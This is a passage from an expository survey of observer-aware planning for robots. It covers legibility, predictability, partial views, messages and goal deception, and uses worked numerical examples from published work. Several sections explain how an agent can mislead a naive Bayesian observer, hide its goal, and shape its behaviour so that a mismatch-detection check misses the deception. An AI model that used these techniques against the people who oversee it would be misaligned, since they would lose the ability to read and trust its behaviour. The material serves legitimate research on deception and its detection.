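A reward that counts only errors can give the agent a reason not to finish its task. Without discounting, planners usually require that at least one policy is certain to finish and that any policy that might never finish has a value of minus infinity. A problem that meets both conditions is a *stochastic shortest path problem*, and its optimal policy always finishes.

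The first version of *How to Exhibit More Predictable Behaviors*, from April 2024, said that predicting states always gives a well-defined problem of this kind. In 2025, Lepers and colleagues wrote that predicting states can produce a policy that never finishes. A very small example shows that the later statement is right.

Suppose a robot in a room has two actions. *Try* gets it out with probability 0.4 and otherwise leaves it in the room. *Wait* always leaves it there. The task reward is −1 per step until the robot is out. Trying at every step gets it out in 2.5 steps on average, so the value is −2.5. Waiting one step first would lower the value to −3.5, so the observer expects the robot to try.

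If the observer bets on the next state, the best bet is that the robot will still be in the room, because even a robot that tries to leave stays there with probability 0.6. A robot that keeps trying eventually gets out, and the observer is wrong on that one step, so the value of this policy is −1. Waiting forever is the most predictable policy because it causes no errors, which gives it a value of 0, the highest possible.

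If the observer bets on actions instead, the robot can't exploit the bets in this way. The observer then bets on *try* at every step, so a robot that waits forever causes infinitely many wrong bets.

More generally, suppose the observer sees everything and predicts the agent's actions. Any action that isn't the single best one for the task adds at least 0.5 to the expected number of errors. An agent with a finite number of expected errors must therefore eventually take only the single best action at every step, which leads it to the goal.

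Any proof for states must fail at this argument's step from correct bets to good actions, because an agent can reach the expected state without taking the expected action. In the example, *wait* produces the most likely result of *try* but has no chance of success. If *try* worked with probability 0.6, the observer would bet that the robot would get out. A robot that waited would then make the observer's bet wrong at every step, and the problem would be well defined.

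Lepers, Lemonnier and colleagues corrected the statement in an October 2024 revision. Their counterexample works the same way, with an action that succeeds only one time in ten.

Their main fix is to penalize the agent for every time step. With a penalty of c per step and no discounting, waiting forever has a value of minus infinity, while trying has a value of −1 − 2.5c. Any positive penalty therefore gets the robot out of the room.

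With discounting, the cost per step, c, can be too small to stop the robot from waiting forever. Waiting forever has a finite value of −c / (1 − γ), and the robot prefers to try only if c is greater than (1 − γ) / γ. With γ = 0.99, this limit is about 0.0101, so a cost of 0.01 would leave the robot waiting.

A cost that is too high causes a different problem, because the agent then simply minimises the number of steps. In the earlier choice between a room and a corridor, the corridor saved half an error but took two more steps, so the robot would choose it only if each step cost less than 0.25. The revised paper suggests a cost of 1, which guarantees that the agent finishes but would rule out this detour. The 2025 paper suggests a small weight on the task reward, which preserves more of the predictable behaviour.

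The problem also disappears if the effect of every action is certain and the observer expects only the best actions. It can return if the observer allows for lapses. Suppose one action takes the robot out of the room for certain and three others leave it where it is. With β = 1, the observer gives the exit action a probability of 0.475, more than any other single action. But the three useless actions have a combined probability of 0.525, so the observer predicts that the robot will stay, and a robot that never leaves is again never mispredicted.

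Having the observer predict the agent's actions is safe only if the observer can see where the agent is. Lepers and colleagues (2025) describe a maze with hidden corridors in which the observer keeps correctly predicting that the agent will move down but is wrong about where the agent is, and the agent never reaches its goal.

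## Observers who see only part, and explicit messages

Someone who watches a robot through a doorway misses most of what it does. If the robot moves in a way meant to reveal its goal while it is out of sight, the observer learns nothing from that movement. A planner can deal with this by modelling what the observer can see, or by letting the robot send messages.

### Actions that look alike

In *A Unified Framework for Planning in Adversarial and Cooperative Environments*, Kulkarni, Srivastava and Kambhampati (2019) describe an observer who follows activity at a port through sensors. The sensors register that a crate has been loaded onto a ship or that new cargo has arrived, but not which crates are involved. The observer also knows what the port held at the start. Suppose it held one red crate. If the port loads that crate before taking in new cargo, the observer can work out that the red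 crate is on the ship. If the new cargo arrives first, the crate on the ship could be the red one or a new one. Both plans have the same cost and achieve the same goal.

Kulkarni and colleagues call this kind of problem *controlled observability planning*. Actions have certain effects, and each action, together with the state it leads to, produces one observation. Several different actions may produce the same observation. The observer's belief is simply the set of states that the observer can't rule out, without any probabilities. After an observation o, the new set is

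b′ = every state that some action could reach from a state in b while producing o.

A plan is *j-legible* if the final set contains states that satisfy at most j of the candidate goals, and *k-ambiguous* if it contains states that satisfy at least k. The planner therefore looks for observations that fit few goals when the aim is to inform the observer, and many when the aim is to hide the goal.

The same method works when the observer knows the goal but not the plan. To make the plan easy to guess, the planner looks for observations that fit only similar plans. One measure of the difference between two plans is the share of their combined actions that appear in only one plan. For plans with the actions {a, b, c} and {b, c, d}, this is 2 out of 4, or 0.5.

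Using sets instead of probabilities spares the designer from guessing the observer's β. But the observer then doesn't expect efficient behaviour, so a goal that the robot would have to be pursuing very wastefully counts as much as an obvious one. An observer who sees a robot take Detour learns nothing about its goal, because a robot with either goal could take it.

Being clear early also doesn't make an agent more legible under this definition, which assumes that the observer receives the observations only after the agent has finished. In a 2018 version of the paper, Kulkarni and colleagues describe a robot that assembles either chairs or tables. Both have legs, so the robot can make its task clear by starting with the seat or the back. But by the definition, a robot that starts with the legs and adds the seat last is just as legible.

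In a demonstration from the 2018 version, a robot adds sugar to a cup in front of a person who thinks it might add salt. To be legible, the robot asks the person to pass the labelled sugar, so the person is paying attention and can see what the robot picks up. To hide the ingredient, it asks the person to stir something and takes sugar from an unlabelled container while they stir. The robot affects both what there is to see and whether the person is looking.

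Sometimes no plan is clear enough. In tests on standard planning problems, with a limit of three possible goals, 3 of 15 block-stacking problems and 1 of 10 robot-gripper problems had no legible solution. If the observer's sensors can't tell two goals apart, the agent can't reveal or rule out just one of them by reordering its actions.

*Signaling Friends and Head-Faking Enemies Simultaneously* (2019) extends the approach to separate observers by searching for a single plan that is as clear as possible to one and as ambiguous as possible to another.

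### Not seeing the robot is also evidence

Lepers and colleagues extended the OAMDP to observers who have only a partial view. In their model, the PO-OAMDP, both actions and observations are probabilistic. The model adds a set Ω of possible observations, one of which is "nothing", and an *observation function* O(a, s′, o), which gives the probability that the observer receives observation o when action a leads to state s′.

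The model also replaces the agent's type with a *target variable* ψ, whose value depends on the latest transition:

ψ = φ(s, a, s′).

The target can be a fixed goal, a goal that changes along the way, or the agent's next action, so the same model also covers predictability. It can also be a fact about the world. In one of Lepers and colleagues' examples, an observer wants to know which doors in an office are locked. If the robot goes out of sight and reappears in a place it could only have reached by going through two particular doors, the observer can infer that both are unlocked without having seen either.

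The observer now has to keep track of where the agent might be as well as what it might want. The state s therefore includes hidden facts such as the goal, and the belief b covers whole states. After observation o, the observer updates it by

b′(s′) ∝ Σ O(a, s′, o) · T(s, a, s′) · π̂(a | s) · b(s), summed over the states s and actions a.

This is called *filtering*. The observer considers everything the agent could have been doing, moves each possibility one step forward, and weights it by how well it fits the observation. The observer's belief in a fixed goal is then the total probability of all the states with that goal.

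Suppose the observer of the nine-cell grid can see only the bottom right cell. The robot starts in the middle of the bottom row, and after one step the observer hasn't seen it. A robot heading for A would have stayed out of that cell with probability 0.90, and one heading for B with probability 0.55. The observer's belief in A therefore rises to

0.90 / (0.90 + 0.55) ≈ 0.62.

The observer doesn't know where the robot is. The robot could be in the bottom left cell heading for A, in the centre heading for A, or in the centre heading for B, and the observer gives each of these a probability of 0.31. The remaining 0.07 is the probability that the robot wants B and has gone the wrong way.

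If the observer notices a robot in the visible cell only half the time, not seeing it is weaker evidence for A. The probabilities of seeing nothing become 0.95 for A and 0.775 for B, and the observer's belief in A rises only to 0.55.

The planner can still treat the problem as an MDP over pairs of a state and the observer's belief. When detection is random, the same step can lead to several beliefs, and the planner averages over them.

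This works because the model assumes that the agent knows what the observer has observed. Lepers and colleagues consider this assumption realistic mainly when the agent's actions fully determine the observation, as with a camera that has a fixed view. The assumption is harder to justify when detection is random. For example, a robot that crosses a room in front of someone who is reading may be unable to tell whether they looked up.

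Lepers and colleagues also proved that any OAMDP with the standard Bayesian update can be converted into a PO-OAMDP with the same optimal policies. The conversion adds the type to the state and keeps it fixed. Each type has its own transition function and rewards, and the observer sees the physical part of the state but not the type.

The agent needs an extra type of its own, because its actions may have different effects from those of the types the observer considers. This type gives the planner the agent's true transition function. The observer assigns it a probability of 0 from the start, so adding it doesn't change the observer's beliefs from those in the original problem.

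In the proof, the observer sees states but not actions, which matches the version of the update that sums over all the actions that could have led to a state. If the observer also sees actions, a designer can include the action in the observation.

### Stepping in and out of view

Lepers and colleagues tested the model in mazes where most cells were hidden from the observer. One was an open space with three possible goals, where the observer could see the agent only in a single row of cells or when it reached its goal.

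The observer expected the agent to lose 0.01 points per move and 1 point for hitting a wall, and the temperature τ was 0.01, so β was 100. For moves, this is equivalent to β = 1 with a loss of 1 point per move. A step in the wrong direction wastes two moves, so the observer considers it possible but about seven times less likely than an efficient one.

When its goal was on the left, the legible agent went to the leftmost visible cell instead of entering the visible row at the nearest point, which would have made the middle goal seem slightly more likely. It then moved out of view and back to that cell several times before continuing to the goal. Disappearing from that cell was also informative, because an agent with another goal would have been more likely to appear in the next visible cell along. When its goal was in the middle, the agent behaved similarly at a cell in the middle of the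 row.

The agent returns because a long hidden stretch lies ahead, and it will lose points on every step if the observer is still in doubt. Suppose n hidden steps remain, the agent loses p points per step because of the observer's doubt, and a return visit takes two steps and halves the doubt. The agent loses n · p points if it leaves now and about 2p + n · p/2 if it makes one more visit first, so the visit is better whenever n is greater than 4.

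This condition doesn't depend on p, so if more than four steps remain, an agent that cares only about the observer's belief will prefer another visit, however small the doubt has become, and will never leave. If a task reward subtracts c points per step, as in Lepers and colleagues' maze, the visit is worthwhile only if p is greater than 4c / (n − 4). For c = 0.01 and n = 10, the agent stops returning once p, the per-step penalty for the doubt, falls below about 0.007. In a smaller maze, with the goal close to the visible row, the agent went straight to the goal without any return visits.

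The table compares the observer-aware policy with two others. The task-optimal policy reaches the goal as efficiently as possible. The noisy policy, which makes occasional mistakes, is the one the observer expects. Values closer to zero are better, but they can't be compared across rows because the rewards and some of the mazes differ.

| Aim | Observer-aware | Task-optimal | Noisy |
|---|---|---|---|
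| Legibility, left goal | −3.59 | −4.12 | −6.76 |
| Legibility, middle goal | −3.10 | −3.56 | −7.59 |
| Legibility, detection 50% | −3.02 | −3.26 | −4.32 |
| Explicability | −1.05 | −1.51 | −3.09 |
| Predictable actions | −1.61 | −3.41 | −6.30 |
| Predictable states | −2.46 | −8.40 | −10.99 |

The noisy policy is a weak baseline because its lapses prolong the trip, and every extra step can add another penalty. The improvement in legibility over the task-optimal policy is smaller, about 13% for the left and middle goals and 7% with unreliable detection. The gains in predictability are much larger.

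The improvement also makes the trip longer. For the middle goal, the task values correspond to about 20 moves for the legible agent and 12 for the task-optimal one.

In the maze with unreliable detection, the agent could reach the left goal by a short route or by a longer one with more visible cells. It took the short route when the observer always noticed it in a visible cell, and the longer one when the observer noticed it only half the time. At that rate, passing through three visible cells instead of one reduces an agent's chance of going unnoticed from one in two to one in eight. The agent could also have waited in view on the short route until the observer noticed it, but that would have taken time too.

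All these scores come from the modelled observer. A person who saw a robot step in and out of view several times might conclude that it was stuck, but the legibility reward can't account for this reaction because it doesn't include the random type θ0. With the explicability reward, which includes θ0, the agent crossed the visible row once, at a point that suited all three goals, and then went to its own goal.

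### A waiter that stays in view

A person's view also depends on which way they are facing. In *Observer-Aware Legibility for Social Navigation*, Taylor, Mamantov and Admoni (2022) planned paths for a robot waiter that must show a seated customer which of two tables it is heading for.

They replaced Dragan and Srinivasa's weights, which favour the early part of a movement, with weights for how well the customer can see the robot:

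visibility = max(1 − angle / 60°, 0).

The angle is measured from the direction the customer is looking. A robot straight ahead counts in full, one 30° to the side counts half, and one more than 60° to the side doesn't count. A path's score is the product of the visibility and the belief in the true table, averaged over time.

The belief depends only on the robot's current position, not its earlier path, because a customer who has just seen the robot doesn't know how it got there. For each table, the planner compares the shortest route through that position with the shortest route overall. Unlike the observer in a PO-OAMDP, this customer also infers nothing from not having seen the robot.

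Taylor and colleagues tested the method online with 300 people, who watched videos of a simulated restaurant from five seats at one of the tables. The robot took six paths to each of the two destinations. Five were each planned for a different seat, and the sixth was a standard legible path that ignored what the customer could see. Each participant watched all 60 combinations of seat, destination and path, and moved a slider to show how sure they were of the robot's destination.

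The planned paths helped people with a poor view. From the worst seat, the share of the path in view rose from 25% to 44% when the robot went to the other table and to 43% when it came to the participant's own. Participants there identified the correct table for more of the final approach and were more confident of it overall. The same was true of the next seat, and of the middle seat when the robot came to the participant's own table.

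The planned paths didn't help people in the two seats with the best views when the robot came to their table. For one of these seats, the share of the path in view rose from 41% to 100%. But a person in that seat could already see the start of the standard path, where the robot made its intention clear, so the extra viewing time helped little. Averaged over all five seats, the planned paths made no significant difference to participants' confidence in the correct table.

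They also caused more hesitation when the robot came to the participant's own table. From the worst seat, participants became unsure again an average of 0.59 times per video after making up their minds, compared with 0.34 times on the standard path. From the next seat, the figures were 0.81 and 0.38.

Taylor and colleagues suspect that sharp turns caused the problem. On a path planned for the worst seat, the robot was always closer to the correct table, so the model treated its position as clear. But after the turn, the robot may have looked as if it would pass by. In their comments, 158 participants said they judged by the direction of movement and 63 by the distance to the tables. Another 92 mentioned the robot's eyes or where it was looking, which the model ignored. A summary of Taylor's later thesis from Carnegie Mellon University describes a robot's heading and apparent gaze as very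 important in navigation.

A path that is clear from one seat may be less clear from the next. When the robot went to the other table, people often did worse on paths planned for someone else than on paths planned for them. Of two neighbours seated at the same angle to the person the path was planned for, the one on the side with the better view of the room did better. A planner therefore can't serve a whole table just by planning for the person in the middle. Adding up everyone's scores may neglect the people with the worst views, but prioritising those people may make the path worse for everyone else.

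Participants watched the robot in videos with a fixed view, so they couldn't look around, and they had no other task. A customer who is eating or talking would probably see less of the robot, but could also turn to look at it as it approached.

*Legibot* (2024) uses a similar approach for service robots. It leaves out the parts of a path that the person can't see and adds a penalty for leaving their field of view. The penalty rises smoothly so that the robot doesn't change course abruptly at the edge.

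If a planner ignores what the observer can see, a path meant to be legible can be less legible than an ordinary one. *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* gives an example in which the observer sees only one region of the space. The path that would be clearest to someone who saw everything mostly misses that region and scores 0.333 for legibility, while a straight line scores 0.440. A path planned for the observer's region scores only slightly higher, at 0.452, because staying in view for longer would mean moving towards the wrong goals.

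### Adding messages

A message may work better than movement when movement can't make a goal clear, or can do so only with a long detour. In Miura and Zilberstein's 2024 *communicative OAMDP* (Com-OAMDP), the agent chooses an action a and a message m at every step, where m can be *nil* if the agent sends nothing. Messages can lower the agent's score, but they don't affect the physical state. A driverless car, for example, might flash its headlights to show whether it will yield.

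The observer treats a message as further evidence:

b′(θ) ∝ T(s, a, s′ | θ) · π̂(a | s, θ) · P̂(m | θ) · b(θ).

A Com-OAMDP is still an OAMDP, because an action and a message can be treated together as one larger action. It adds P̂(m | θ), the probability the observer assigns to an agent of type θ sending message m.

In Miura and Zilberstein's version, each message is true of some types and false of others. The observer expects a true message with probability α, a false one with probability ε, and no message with probability 1 − α − ε. The observer divides α equally among the true messages and ε equally among the false ones.

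Their example is a maze with five possible goals. A, C and D are green, and B and E are blue. Each goal is also either a square or a circle, so a robot with any goal can send two true messages and two false ones. With α = 0.4 and ε = 0.1, the values in their experiments, each true message has probability 0.2 and each false one 0.05. The message "green" is therefore four times as likely from a robot with a green goal as from one with a blue goal. Silence has probability 0.5 whatever the goal, so the observer learns nothing from it.

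The robot's goal is C. It starts by moving north-east, which is efficient for reaching A, C and E but not B or D. After a few steps, the observer considers A, C and E about equally likely. The robot then sends "green", which makes E less likely. Next it sends "square", which makes A less likely because A is a circle, and leaves C as the most likely goal.

Miura and Zilberstein point out that the robot could have sent "green" at once, but A, C and D would all have remained likely. Instead, it waits until its movements have made D unlikely, so that after the message only A and C remain as main candidates.

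As an illustration, suppose all five goals start with a probability of 0.2. Sending "green" at once raises the belief in C by 0.09, to 0.29. If the movements first bring A, C and E to 0.30 each and B and D to 0.05, the same message raises the belief in C by 0.11, to 0.41.

However, Bayes' rule gives the same result in either order. If the robot sends "green" first and then makes the same movements, the belief in C also ends up at 0.41 and is higher along the way. A robot that will definitely send the message and is sure of its route therefore gains little by waiting, apart from a slightly smaller discounted cost.

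Waiting makes more sense when the robot might not need the message. In this maze, one move in ten goes astray. If the robot's path had instead left the observer's belief at 0.30 each for A, C and D and 0.05 each for B and E, "green" would have raised the belief in C only from 0.30 to 0.32, because all the likely goals were already green. A robot that waits can see which goals are still likely after it moves, and send a message only if it distinguishes between them.

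The model's observer is easier to influence than a person would be. Each message counts as new evidence, so the robot can keep raising the belief in C by repeating "green" and "square", even though a person would learn little from hearing them again. Only the penalty for sending messages discourages this. A person might also wonder why the robot had kept quiet when it could have helped. Miura and Zilberstein's experiments tested search methods, not human observers, so they don't show whether values such as 0.4 and 0.1 match how much people would trust a robot's messages.

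### Explaining a slip

Messages can also help an observer tell a mistake in movement from a mistake in understanding. In another of Miura and Zilberstein's examples, a robot arm sorts waste into compost, recycling and trash bins. The observer isn't sure whether the robot knows that nappies belong in the trash or thinks they belong in the compost. The arm sometimes drops an item into the wrong bin, so a nappy in the compost could mean that the robot slipped or that it doesn't know the rule. The robot can announce which bin it is aiming for, but it incurs a penalty for doing so.

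Suppose the robot does know the rule, but the observer gives this a probability of only 0.5. The arm hits the intended bin with probability 0.8 and each of the others with probability 0.1. If a nappy lands in the compost without any message, the observer's belief that the robot knows the rule drops to 0.11. With α = 0.4 and ε = 0.1, a robot that knows the rule announces "trash" with probability 0.4, and one that doesn't know it does so with probability 0.05. If the robot announces "trash" and the nappy still lands in the compost, the message and the slip cancel out, and the belief stays at 0.5.

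The robot has to choose its message before it knows where the nappy will land, so it incurs the message penalty even when the arm works properly and the message adds little. Averaged over all three bins, the announcement raises the observer's belief that the robot knows the rule by about 0.15. If the arm hits the intended bin only half the time, and each of the others a quarter of the time, the average increase is about 0.35. With λ = 0.5 and a message penalty of 0.5 points, the announcement is worthwhile if its effect on the observer's belief lasts at least two steps for this less reliable arm, or at least four for the more reliable one.

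## Hiding the goal, and observers who suspect it

An agent may have good reason to keep its goal private. Masters and Sardina give the example of a convoy taking an important guest to one of five destinations while an assassin's controller watches the route. The planner can use the same model as for legibility, but change the part of the reward that depends on the observer's beliefs.

*Belief Without Behavior* (2026), a study of vision-language models, relies on the same symmetry. An agent that models its partner's beliefs should give clear signals when the two cooperate and misleading ones when they compete. An agent that ignores those beliefs can't deceive. It may show displeasure when its partner approaches, but only because it dislikes what is happening.

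### Showing a false goal, hiding the real one

Masters and Sardina define deception one step at a time. A step is *truthful* if the observer then considers the real goal θ* more likely than any other, and *deceptive* otherwise. *Simulation* occurs when the observer considers some false goal strictly more likely than the real one. Its strength is

max b(θ) − b(θ*), taken over the false goals θ.

*Dissimulation* occurs when some false goal is at least as likely as the real one, so every deceptive step involves it. Its strength is the *entropy* of the observer's belief,

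H(b) = −Σ b(θ) · log₂ b(θ), summed over all the goals.

Entropy is 0 when the observer is certain and highest when all goals seem equally likely, which for two goals gives 1 bit.

In an OAMDP, Miura and Zilberstein reward simulation according to the observer's belief in the false goal, and dissimulation according to the entropy of the observer's beliefs. These rewards can favour different actions. Suppose the robot choosing between Direct and Detour wants B, and the observer has β = 1. Detour misleads the observer by raising the belief in A from 0.5 to 0.69, but leaves the robot two points worse off than Direct. Direct lowers the belief in A to 0.45 and leaves the entropy at 0.99 bits, compared with 0.89 after Detour. A robot rewarded for entropy therefore takes Direct without losing any points.

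Entropy also doesn't depend on which goal is real. With three goals, a belief of 0.4 in the real one and 0.3 in each of the others has an entropy of 1.57 bits, close to the maximum of 1.58, even though the observer's best guess is right. A belief of 0.9 in a false goal and 0.1 in the real one has an entropy of only 0.47 bits. A designer who wants the observer to act on the wrong goal needs the simulation reward.

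Miura and Zilberstein warn that an agent can stay obscure by doing nothing, so, as with legibility, the reward has to give the task enough weight. Suppose the robot on the nine-cell grid can also wait, and waiting gives the observer no information. While the belief stays at 0.5, each step earns 1 − λ for the entropy and loses λ for the time. If λ is below 0.5, every extra step is a net gain and the robot waits forever, but if λ is above 0.5, it takes the most ambiguous route, north-north-west. The designer could instead subtract the missing entropy, 1 − H(b), at each step. Waiting would then earn nothing, and any positive weight on the task would get this robot to A.

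Masters and Sardina met a similar problem with paths, since an agent can circle a decoy for as long as it likes without getting anywhere. They therefore look at the *last deceptive point*, after which every step is truthful, and measure how much closer to the goal the agent has come by then. For an observer who judges each goal by the extra cost of the route so far, this point can't be closer to the real goal than

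(c + a − b) / 2,

where a is the cost of getting from the start to the real goal, b from the start to the false goal, and c from one goal to the other. If there are several false goals, the smallest value applies.

If the real goal is on the best route to the false one, then b = a + c and the limit is 0, so the agent can hide its goal until it stops. If the false goal is on the best route to the real one, the limit is c, and the agent reveals its real goal as soon as it passes the false one. On the nine-cell grid, a and b are both 3 and c is 2, so the limit is 1. The route north-north-west reaches this limit and is a shortest path, so deception doesn't always require a longer route.

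### An observer who expects a feint

All these results use an observer who makes the keyhole assumption, which is that the agent doesn't know it is being watched. Masters and Sardina call such an observer naive and consider the assumption reasonable for a first or only encounter. Even then, people may notice things the model leaves out. When an agent reaches a decoy and keeps going, a human observer can tell that the decoy isn't its goal, but a formula that compares only costs may continue to rate the decoy as more likely for some time.

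Miura and Zilberstein use an example with two goals, X and Y, to show how the assumption fails. An agent that wants X goes towards Y to mislead the observer. If the observer expects this, going towards Y suggests that the agent wants X.

A numerical example with Direct and Detour shows the reversal. Suppose a robot that wants B earns 10 points times the probability the observer assigns to A. Detour raises this probability by 0.24 compared with Direct, which adds 2.4 points. Detour otherwise scores 2 points lower, so the robot still takes it. A robot that wants A and earns the same reward for the observer's belief in B takes Direct, which would score highest even without that reward. An observer who knows how both robots behave will take Detour as proof that the robot wants B, although a naive observer takes it as evidence for A.

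### Why misleading needs a mistaken observer

There is a limit to what an agent can do to a Bayesian observer who knows its policy. Let P(h | θ) be the probability that an agent with goal θ produces the history h, and let b₀ be the observer's prior. After seeing h, the observer's belief in θ is

b(θ | h) = b₀(θ) · P(h | θ) / P(h),

where P(h) is the overall probability of h when the agent's goal follows the prior. The average of this belief over all histories is

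Σ P(h) · b(θ | h) = Σ b₀(θ) · P(h | θ) = b₀(θ).

The last step holds because the probabilities P(h | θ) sum to 1 over the histories. The observer's average belief in each goal therefore equals the prior, however the agents behave.

*A Theorem on Bayesian Updating* describes this as a fundamental property of Bayesian updating, then considers what one agent should expect another agent's belief to be. That expectation can differ from the prior when the two agents have different models. If the robots feint as described above and the observer is naive, the observer's belief in A ends at 0.45 after watching an A robot and at 0.69 after watching a B robot. The average is 0.57, although only half the robots want A.

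A similar calculation gives the average belief in whichever goal is true. After history h, the true goal is θ with probability b(θ | h), and the observer's belief in it is also b(θ | h). The average is therefore

Σ P(h) · Σ b(θ | h)² ≥ Σ b₀(θ)²,

because the average of a square is never smaller than the square of the average. For two equally likely goals, an observer who knows the policy gives the true goal a probability of at least 0.5 on average. The naive observer facing feinting robots gives it only 0.38. An agent that misleads observers systematically must therefore be exploiting a mistake in their model of it.

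Hiding a goal can work without such a mistake. The two sides of the inequality are equal when the belief never changes, which happens when agents with different goals behave identically. If A and B robots both take Direct, an observer who knows this learns nothing about their goals. *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences* (Alon, Schulz and colleagues, 2023) compares this to a poker face that stays the same whatever the cards. Masters and Sardina describe an experiment in which drones scouted a ground route by flying over every route that military traffic could use, so the flights gave no clue to which one mattered. Ambiguous observations can have the same effect even when the actions differ.

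The averaging argument doesn't guarantee that the observer will always act well. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow show that a prosecutor can raise the chance that a rational judge convicts, because Bayes' rule fixes only the average of the judge's beliefs.

The same can happen with robots. Suppose one robot in five wants A, and a porter opens the door to A whenever the porter's belief in A is at least 0.5. All the A robots take Detour, and so do a quarter of the B robots. After Detour, the porter's belief in A is

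0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25) = 0.5.

The porter opens the door for 40% of the robots, twice as many as want A, even though the porter knows the policy and its average belief that a robot wants A is 0.2. This works only if the designer can commit all the robots to the policy in advance. If the B robots were free to choose and wanted the door open, they would all take Detour, and the porter would keep the door shut.

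### Levels of reasoning

An agent can plan for a suspicious observer, the observer can take that planning into account, and so on. The table shows this progression for agents that want the observer to infer the wrong goal.

| Level | Who | Assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Agent | Nobody is watching | Usually takes Direct |
| 1 | Observer | The agent is at level 0 | Takes Detour as evidence for A |
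| 2 | Agent | The observer is at level 1 | Takes Direct for A, Detour for B |
| 3 | Observer | The agent is at level 2 | Takes Detour as proof of B |
| 4 | Agent | The observer is at level 3 | Takes Detour for A, Direct for B |

The examples in Miura and Zilberstein's 2024 paper need only the first three levels, with a planner at level 2. The OAMDP also allows higher levels, because the designer can choose any belief function B, including one for an observer who suspects a feint.

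Reasoning at a higher level doesn't always help, because the planner needs to be exactly one level above the observer it faces. The level-4 agent takes the same routes as an honest robot trying to make its goal clear, so its double bluff would give its goal away to a level-1 observer.

Suspicion can also harm honest agents. Suppose the observer believes that a robot is honestly trying to show its goal with probability p and feinting with probability 1 − p. An honest robot takes Detour only if its goal is A, and a feinting robot takes it only if its goal is B. If the two goals are equally likely, the observer's belief in A after seeing Detour is p. When p = 0.5, Detour leaves that belief unchanged, so an honest robot has wasted its effort. When p is lower, Detour reduces the observer's belief in the honest robot's true goal.

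Alon, Schulz and colleagues worked out all five levels for a buyer and a seller. The buyer first walks to an apple or an orange and eats it. The seller sees the choice and sets a price for each fruit, and the buyer then buys one. The buyer's values for the two fruits add up to 10, as do the two walking distances and the two prices.

A level-0 buyer takes the better deal each time. If this buyer walks eight steps for an apple, the level-1 seller infers that apples are worth at least 8 to the buyer and charges just under 8 for the next one. A level-2 buyer who prefers oranges will therefore take a very close apple to make the seller lower the price of oranges. The level-3 seller knows that buyers take a very close apple whatever they prefer, so it ignores that choice and charges the same for both fruits. But if the apple is farther away than the orange, choosing it is strong evidence that the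 buyer likes apples.

A level-4 buyer has little room for further tricks and behaves much like a level-2 buyer. Alon and colleagues conclude that the benefit of deeper reasoning may level off, at least in similar settings. These buyers received no reward for secrecy itself and hid their preferences because the seller would use the information against them. In an OAMDP, the designer has to write the value of secrecy into the reward.

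Reasoning at level 3 can also help a listener understand a cooperative speaker. The Rational Speech Act model, which Miura and Zilberstein mention for comparison, starts with a listener who takes words literally. A speaker chooses words to inform that listener, and a more sophisticated listener interprets the words by assuming that such a speaker chose them.

Suppose a robot's goal is a green square, a green circle or a blue circle, all equally likely, and the robot says "green". A literal listener gives each green goal a probability of 0.5. But a robot heading for the green square could have said "square", which would have identified its goal. If speakers choose each true word in proportion to the probability a literal listener would then give their actual goal, they say "green" with probability 1/3 for the green square and 1/2 for the green circle. A more sophisticated listener, who expects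 speakers to choose this way, therefore gives the green circle a probability of 0.6. The observer in Miura and Zilberstein's message model doesn't make this inference, because it expects all true messages to be equally likely.

### How many levels people use

Alon, Schulz and colleagues cite an estimate by Camerer and colleagues that people reason to an average depth of 1.6 levels. The estimate comes from research on strategic games, where the lowest level may be a player who chooses at random instead of one who pursues a goal, so a designer can't use it directly to decide which row of the table describes a pedestrian. *Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games* (2022) limits its artificial players to two levels of reasoning about others' beliefs, citing earlier work in which deeper reasoning added little.

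People may not suspect anything. *A Dynamic Epistemic Logic with Lying and Theory of Mind Limitations* cites research that people are generally poor at detecting deception and tend to assume that others tell the truth. The research is mainly about what people say, so it only indirectly supports the keyhole assumption for robots' actions.

An agent can also do worse by assuming too many levels. In simulations from *(Mal)adaptive Mentalizing in the Cognitive Hierarchy, and Its Link to Paranoia* (2024), overly cautious agents came to believe that an honest partner was trying to trick them, and lost rewards as a result.

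An observer may be able to notice that something is wrong without understanding the trick. *ℵ-IPOMDP* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2024) uses this idea to defend agents that reason at a low level. Such an agent compares the other agent's behaviour with what it expects. If the two don't match, it stops relying on its beliefs about the other agent and switches to a defensive policy, such as leaving the game. This threat makes manipulation less profitable. In a bargaining game and a zero-sum game, the defence led to more equal outcomes.

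The naive observer with β = 1 expects about 19 robots in 100 to take Detour. If the A robots never take it and the B robots always do, the observer sees 50 in 100 and can tell from the mismatch that the model is wrong. A deceiver who knows about this check can have only 39% of the B robots take Detour, which brings the total back to 19. The observer's average belief in the true goal is then 0.45, compared with 0.38 when all the B robots take Detour, so the check removes most of the deception's effect but not all of it. The check also needs repeated encounters, because a single Detour isn't unusual enough to be suspicious.

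### When the observer acts

The seller matters to the buyer because the seller sets prices. In general, a belief matters to the agent's task only if it changes what someone does. Chakraborti and colleagues distinguish observers who can only improve their view, for example by moving to higher ground, from active observers who have their own goals and can help or obstruct the agent.

In *Planning with Partner Uncertainty Modeling for Efficient Information Revealing in Teamwork*, Lo, Short and Thomaz (2020) plan for a partner who acts. Their robot predicts what the partner will do with and without a piece of information, and reveals it only if the improvement in the team's performance outweighs the drawbacks of revealing it. For example, a robot that brings boxes to someone who assembles parts has little reason to show which box it will bring next if all the boxes have the same contents.

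In Lo and colleagues' main example, a robot and a person walk down a corridor together, and only the robot knows which entrance they will take. The person's best action is to walk straight ahead until they get close to the first entrance, whatever the goal. A standard legible robot would start signalling early, but this robot can wait until the first entrance is near, when a small deviation is enough to show that they are going on to the second. The planner can assign a value to this signal because it predicts that a partner who wrongly expects to use the first entrance will stop there and delay them both.

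Suppose a partner has to wait for the robot at A or B and goes to whichever seems more likely. Choosing correctly saves the team 3 points. The robot's goal is A. If the partner's belief in A starts at 0.5, Detour sends the partner to A and Direct sends them to B, so Detour is worth the 1 point it loses. If the belief starts at 0.9, the partner goes to A in either case, and the robot should take Direct. An OAMDP agent that earned 20 points times the belief in A would still take Detour, because it would earn 1.4 points more than with Direct.

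The designer has to model the partner's goals and decisions as well as their beliefs, but doesn't have to guess how many points a belief is worth.

### Changing the environment

An observer who can't rely on an agent to be open about its goal may be able to change the agent's environment. In *goal recognition design*, which Keren and colleagues introduced in 2014, a designer looks for changes to an environment that force agents to reveal their goals sooner. The main measure, which the designer tries to minimize, is *worst-case distinctiveness*, the greatest distance an agent can travel without revealing its goal.

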